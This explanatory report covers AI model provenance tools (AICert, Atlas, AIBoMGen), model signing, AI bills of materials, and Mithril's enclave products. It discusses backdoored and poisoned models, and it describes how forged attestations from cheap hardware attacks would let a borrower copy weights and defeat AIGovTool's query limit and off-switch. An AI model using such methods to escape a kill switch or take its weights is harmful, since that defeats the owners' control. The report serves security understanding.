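Mithril and its partners sometimes promised more than this. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) presented AICert as a joint project of Mithril and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. They wrote that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and "did not introduce any backdoors". Later in the piece, they acknowledged that the project had yet to address detecting poisoned models and datasets. Huynh had earlier claimed that AICert could prove models were not backdoored. He said the team had tested this by backdooring some models itself, but gave no details.

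Mithril Security's documentation for the tool, *Welcome to AICert!*, is more accurate. It states that AICert does not audit the code or data for threats and leaves that to the community or the user. The claim about backdoors is defensible only in a narrower form. If the user trusts the machine, a certificate can show that the listed code ran on the listed inputs and that nobody altered the weights before AICert hashed them. This rules out an undisclosed ROME edit at the end of the process, but not false information in the listed dataset.

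Someone has to read the data to find such a lie, because a hash doesn't reveal what a dataset contains. Where the data must stay secret, Huynh and Hardouin suggested that a trusted third party, such as a regulator, could audit the process and sign a report, but they doubted that one auditor would be as thorough as a whole community. The copyright claim has another weakness, because the certificate lists only the fine-tuning data and omits the much larger body of text that the base model learned from.

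### From waiting list to prototype

Mithril created the AICert repository on 4 July 2023 and opened a waiting list that month. By the autumn the company had shelved the product. Huynh attributed this to a "lack of demand", with little awareness of AI security risks and only fragmented regulation to encourage companies to use such a tool.

Mithril returned to the project with support from the Future of Life Institute and released a version in 2024. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet described it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning that the company hoped to extend to full training. It ran only on Azure and accepted only data publicly available online. Aguirre and Millet added that no third party had audited it and that its robustness was untested.

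There is little sign that anyone adopted AICert. In May 2025, its GitHub repository had 15 stars (a rough measure of interest) and two copies made by other users. It had last been updated in June 2024. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide by the American research organisation RAND, lists AICert among available products but notes that as of August 2025 it was under development and unfit for production. The wording closely follows Mithril's warning, so RAND probably repeated the warning rather than testing the tool.

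### Atlas and AIBoMGen

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a project at Intel Labs, applies the same idea to every stage of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. Each stage has a signed record that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a user can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model and that model's own inputs. AICert only identifies the base model. If GPT-J and its training had been recorded in such a chain, a copy edited outside the chain would have matched no record.

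Atlas also requires less trust in the cloud provider. Training runs inside an enclave, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's owner, and a public log stores the records so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Users still have to trust the hardware and whoever runs the log. In preliminary tests, these protections added less than 8% to training time. The prototype covered two fine-tuning tasks with fairly small models, and Spoczynski and colleagues describe attestation of GPUs, which large models need for training, as an unsolved problem.

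*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Ghent University that works without special hardware. The platform trains the model itself and signs a record of what it did. Developers can upload data and settings but cannot run their own code, because that code might falsify the record. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

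In return, developers can use only the few approved types of training that the platform supports, none of them for language models. Users must also trust whoever operates it, and the team suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. Like AICert, AIBoMGen is a proof of concept. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that poisoned data in a valid format will evade detection.

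### Model signing

Signatures have spread further than provenance certificates, probably because they require much less of developers. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released a free tool for signing models of any size or format (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). They developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

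According to OpenSSF (2025), publishers can sign models with a company key, with a certificate they issue to themselves, or through Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users checking a Sigstore signature enter the identity they expect the signer to have. Someone who entered EleutherAI's real identity would therefore have seen the check fail on the forged copy.

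NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting the standard. In a case study, OpenSSF describes a hub that verifies signatures automatically and displays the result. The display has to show who signed the model, because the owner of a lookalike account can sign models too.

A signature also doesn't show what happened to a model before the publisher signed it. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, but notes that this protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, set out a path from signed models towards tamper-proof records about them in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance approved that September.

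Voluntary signing will probably leave many models unsigned, and as long as unsigned models are common, a missing signature doesn't give users a reason to suspect tampering. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software and found that mandatory signing increased the number of signatures, while dedicated tools improved their quality.

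### AI bills of materials

Mithril presented AICert's certificate as a form of AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the data, code and other components used to build a model. The term comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the parts of a program. In November 2023, when AICert was new, the US Army asked companies for information on AIBOMs, as Aguirre and Millet noted.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what such a document should contain. It divides the contents into seven groups, one of which covers security. None of the groups is mandatory, and the working group concedes that the document alone is "not sufficient" to secure the supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Allan Friedman, who used to lead the US government's work on software bills of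 materials, told the magazine that many of the groups are hard to measure or define consistently across organisations. The French cybersecurity agency expects revisions as AI develops (ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts this voluntary guidance with parallel EU AI Act duties that will be binding once they take effect. In July 2026, governments also updated the minimum contents of ordinary software bills of materials, and these minimums apply to AI software too, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

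Use remains limited, although the two main standards for software bills of materials now have fields for AI models. Vandendriessche and colleagues blame low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the documents up to date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes growing discussion among governments, standards bodies and security companies.

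Disclosure rules also depend on developers being honest. Aguirre and Millet objected that the EU AI Act requires detailed documentation but provides no technical way to verify it.

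## Mithril's secure-enclave products and the company's change of direction

Unlike AICert, most of Mithril's products were meant to let people use an AI model on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read the data or copy the model. They relied mainly on enclaves, the hardware-shielded areas of memory that Atlas also uses.

### How an enclave keeps the machine's owner out

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or crossing a network. A program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the operating system can then read it in memory. With an enclave, readable data exists only inside the processor. The processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from the enclave's part of memory, and it encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the contents of those chips gets only encrypted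 data.

Mithril's first product, BlindAI, used Intel's version of this technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). For example, a hospital might want a provider's model to analyse patient records. The provider starts the BlindAI server inside an enclave, and the machine produces an attestation, which contains a hash of the loaded code and is signed with a key that traces back to Intel. The hospital's client software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published BlindAI code. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the client opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and sends the records through it. The provider's staff run the machine but can't read the records or the model's answer.

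The hospital needs the attestation because it doesn't trust the provider. An untrusted operator could pretend to have put a program in an enclave, as Bursell (2025) explained in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. But like an AICert certificate, an attestation doesn't show that the code is correct. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent technology, stresses this limit. A BlindAI server could forward every record to another company from inside a genuine enclave.

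The same mechanism can protect a model from the owner of the machine it runs on. The model's developer checks the attestation and sends the weights into the enclave only if the check succeeds.

In 2023 the security company Quarkslab audited BlindAI for Mithril. It found nothing critical or exploitable, but reported one low-severity issue and seven informational ones (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). The low-severity issue was that the server could not move data to disk when its memory filled up, so someone could make it unavailable by sending it enough models. The informational issues included unmaintained software components and the server's use of zero instead of a fresh number when it requested its attestation. Fresh numbers help distinguish a new attestation from a replayed old one.

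Millet later wrote in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that the audit had found "no vulnerabilities", although Quarkslab had classed the low-severity finding as one. More seriously, the audit covered only the server. Goudarzi and colleagues advised Mithril to harden the client software too, because attackers could easily get in through it. The client decides whether an enclave is genuine, so a flaw there could expose the hospital's records even if the server works as intended.

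### AIGovTool: lending a model to someone untrusted

In the second half of 2023, Mithril and the Future of Life Institute used BlindAI to build AIGovTool. It is meant for a "custodian" who owns a valuable model and a "borrower" who wants to run it on their own machines. Normally the borrower would receive the weights and could copy them or use them without limit. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the tool is supposed to prevent this:

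1. The custodian supplies an enclave server that contains no model, and sets the number of queries the borrower may make.
2. The borrower starts the server, which contacts the custodian's own server and sends an attestation.
3. The custodian's server checks that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected code, including the code that enforces the restrictions. The two servers agree on an encryption key.
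4. The custodian's server sends the encrypted weights, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. Before each query, the enclave server checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has queries left. When they run out, it refuses further requests until the custodian grants more.

The last step lets the custodian turn the model off. If they shut down their server, the enclave gets no more approvals and stops answering. The borrower can't get around this by unplugging the network cable, since that also cuts off the approvals. The drawback is that an accidental network failure stops the model too.

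Mithril demonstrated the query limit and the off-switch with COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model. Counting queries works reasonably well there because each query takes a similar amount of computation. It would be a poor measure for a language model, where one user may request a sentence and another a long report. A query count also doesn't show what the borrower uses the answers for.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggested a larger use, in which the United States could lease advanced models to allied countries while keeping the weights secret from the ally and the ally's data secret from the United States. It also acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily deployable, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Mithril's published instructions set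 the tool up on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Microsoft has physical control of the machine, so they do not reproduce the hardest case, in which the ally leasing the model can open the computer.

In the summer of 2024, AIGovTool was still a proof of concept. Millet announced plans to support GPUs, let several parties jointly own a model, and add a switch that slows a model down instead of stopping it.

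### BlindLlama and BlindChat

Huynh said Mithril abandoned BlindAI because SGX tied it to Intel processors and those processors could not reach the speed Mithril wanted. Large language models made the problem worse because they need GPUs, which SGX does not cover.

Mithril therefore started again in 2023 with BlindLlama, a system for running models on GPUs, and BlindChat, a chat assistant that used it. Users could query Llama 2 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, from a browser. Another version of BlindChat ran entirely on the user's device, which avoids the need to trust a server but requires a smaller model.

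According to Millet, Nvidia offered no GPU with confidential computing when the work began. Mithril worked around this by using a virtual TPM (vTPM), as AICert does. A user's client could check the vTPM's record to confirm that the server ran Mithril's published system, which gives administrators no access to the data. Mithril wanted to prevent even its own staff from reading conversations.

However, a vTPM does not encrypt memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that in a standard cloud set-up, the software that manages the virtual machines can read their memory. The cloud provider controls that software and also supplies the vTPM. BlindLlama ran only on Azure, so although its users no longer had to trust Mithril's administrators, they did have to trust Microsoft. That may be acceptable to a bank that already keeps its records on Azure.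 Mithril called BlindLlama an enclave, but it offered less protection than BlindAI, where the hardware was supposed to keep out the cloud provider as well.

OpenAI supported the work through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, launched in June 2023 to help people who defend against cyberattacks. Huynh argued in *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* that defenders hesitate to use AI because they would have to send sensitive data to its providers. The grant was to pay for extending BlindLlama from single packaged programs to services made up of many such programs, managed with the widely used system Kubernetes. Mithril promised to publish a minimal operating system for Azure, client software and documentation.

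### From privacy to web agents

Mithril had tried other products, including BastionLab, which was for organisations such as hospitals that wanted outside researchers to analyse their data without seeing individual records. It used differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any result can reveal about one person. Huynh wrote that having to adapt every operation to this method made the software very complex, and that the market for such data sharing was not mature enough.

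In early March 2024 Huynh entered a hackathon in San Francisco, hoping to win an Apple Vision Pro headset. He built a program that turned plain-language instructions into code for controlling a web browser. He didn't win, but he released the program as open source, and it reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. After what he called a very short exchange with his team, Mithril moved its resources to the project.

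In his post introducing the project, which he named LaVague, Huynh conceded that the company's focus on enclaves had "not borne the fruits we hoped for". He wrote that Mithril, as a start-up, needed to find a product that enough customers wanted. The company continued its work on enclaves with partners such as the Future of Life Institute.

LaVague became a framework for building web agents, programs that pursue a goal by clicking and typing on websites. One language model turns the goal and the current page into an instruction, and another component turns the instruction into code and runs it. The LaVague repository warns that running code written by a language model in this way is unsafe and recommends isolating it from the rest of the computer. Although the company was founded to keep data away from AI providers, LaVague by default recorded the addresses and fragments of the contents of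 the pages it acted on for its developers. Users could turn this off.

Huynh's last documented activity under his own name was in late May 2024, when he posted on Hugging Face as dhuynh95. He compared how well LaVague and other AI assistants could find a recent research paper, and advertised a webinar on web agents for 30 May.

Later that year H Company, a Paris start-up that builds AI agents, bought Mithril. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) quotes H's chief executive, Charles Kantor, as saying that the company wanted Mithril's security expertise and talent. Mithril's web-automation product "was not our angle", he said, and H did not use the technology. H thus valued Mithril for its security expertise, although Mithril had been moving away from that field. The article does not mention Huynh, so it leaves open whether he joined H.

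### Cheap attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that enclaves are easier to break than Mithril had assumed in its designs, at least for someone who can open the computer. They used interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a server's processor and its memory.

KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had built the device for their Battering RAM attack for less than 50 euros. The attack gives access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that worked on servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier estimates had put the cost at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also have taken control of the operating system.

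Both attacks exploit the fact that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. If an enclave stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, an observer who has learned the ciphertext for "yes" will recognise it from then on. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the variation to protect up to a terabyte, roughly the scale large AI models need.

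They also extracted the key an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestations. With it, they could produce valid-looking attestations for programs running outside any enclave. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation check for confidential GPUs by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

This matters most where the borrower holds the machine, as in AIGovTool. A borrower with a stolen key could use an ordinary program to send the custodian a forged attestation. The custodian's server would accept it and send the weights, which the borrower could copy to run the model elsewhere. The query limit and the off-switch would then have no effect. AIGovTool used a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, the generation that Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap targeted.

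When a hospital sends records to an AI company, the records are safer if the company rents its servers from a large cloud provider than if it owns them, because the company's staff can't physically access the rented servers.

The manufacturers do not consider this a defect they must fix. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel confirmed that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of what its technology is meant to withstand, and AMD takes the same position. SecurityWeek observed that neither company seemed concerned about Battering RAM, since it requires physical access. Under AMD's model, customers must trust the company that houses the machine not to tamper with the hardware, but *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the same company usually runs the cloud software they are supposed to distrust.

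A software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. He proposes that organisations sign certificates for the individual processors they own, so that users can check who looks after a machine. In his tests the check added about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers. Such checks help customers of a well-guarded data centre, but do little for AIGovTool's custodian, who already knows that the machine belongs to the borrower. The custodian and the borrower would do better to put the machine in the data centre of a third party they both trust.

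Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors, the secret behind the key that signs attestations. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied what a cloud operator can infer by watching an Intel-protected virtual machine from outside. They could reconstruct a prompt by recording which parts of memory a language model used while splitting the prompt into tokens. They point out that most services exclude this kind of leak from the threats they promise to resist.

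### Private AI services today

Several large companies now offer roughly what BlindChat promised. According to Gloria Z, Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil all now run private AI services. The user's app checks an attestation, then opens an encrypted connection to a protected virtual machine, where the model generates the response. The companies also have to publish logs of their releases or provide ways to audit the code, so that outsiders can check what the software does.

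Attestation is hard to get right. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and warned against leaving settings out of the attested hash, because an operator could then change how the software behaves without changing the attestation.

The hardware that BlindLlama lacked now exists. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project with Tinfoil that uses recent Nvidia GPUs with a protected area of memory. The weights travel encrypted, and the model's owner releases the key only after checking the enclave, much as AIGovTool's custodian does. The user also checks the enclave, so the design protects both the weights and the prompts. Red Hat presents it as exploratory work, not a supported product.

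Huynh had expected AI vendors to offer confidential versions of their services to banks, insurers, drug companies and hospitals. Gloria Z sees the number of companies now building such services as a sign of demand. It is reasonable evidence that providers think privacy is worth paying for, but weaker evidence that customers do, since people who use WhatsApp or an iPhone get the protection as part of a product they chose for other reasons. Awareness of confidential computing was still patchy in February 2025. When Bursell, who directs an industry consortium for the technology, asked his audience at an AI security talk who had heard of it, about half had.

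Huynh seems to have been right that private AI processing would spread, but much of it has come from companies that already own the phones, apps or data centres involved. Start-ups can still enter the field, as Tinfoil has, using confidential GPUs that Mithril did not have when it began BlindLlama.
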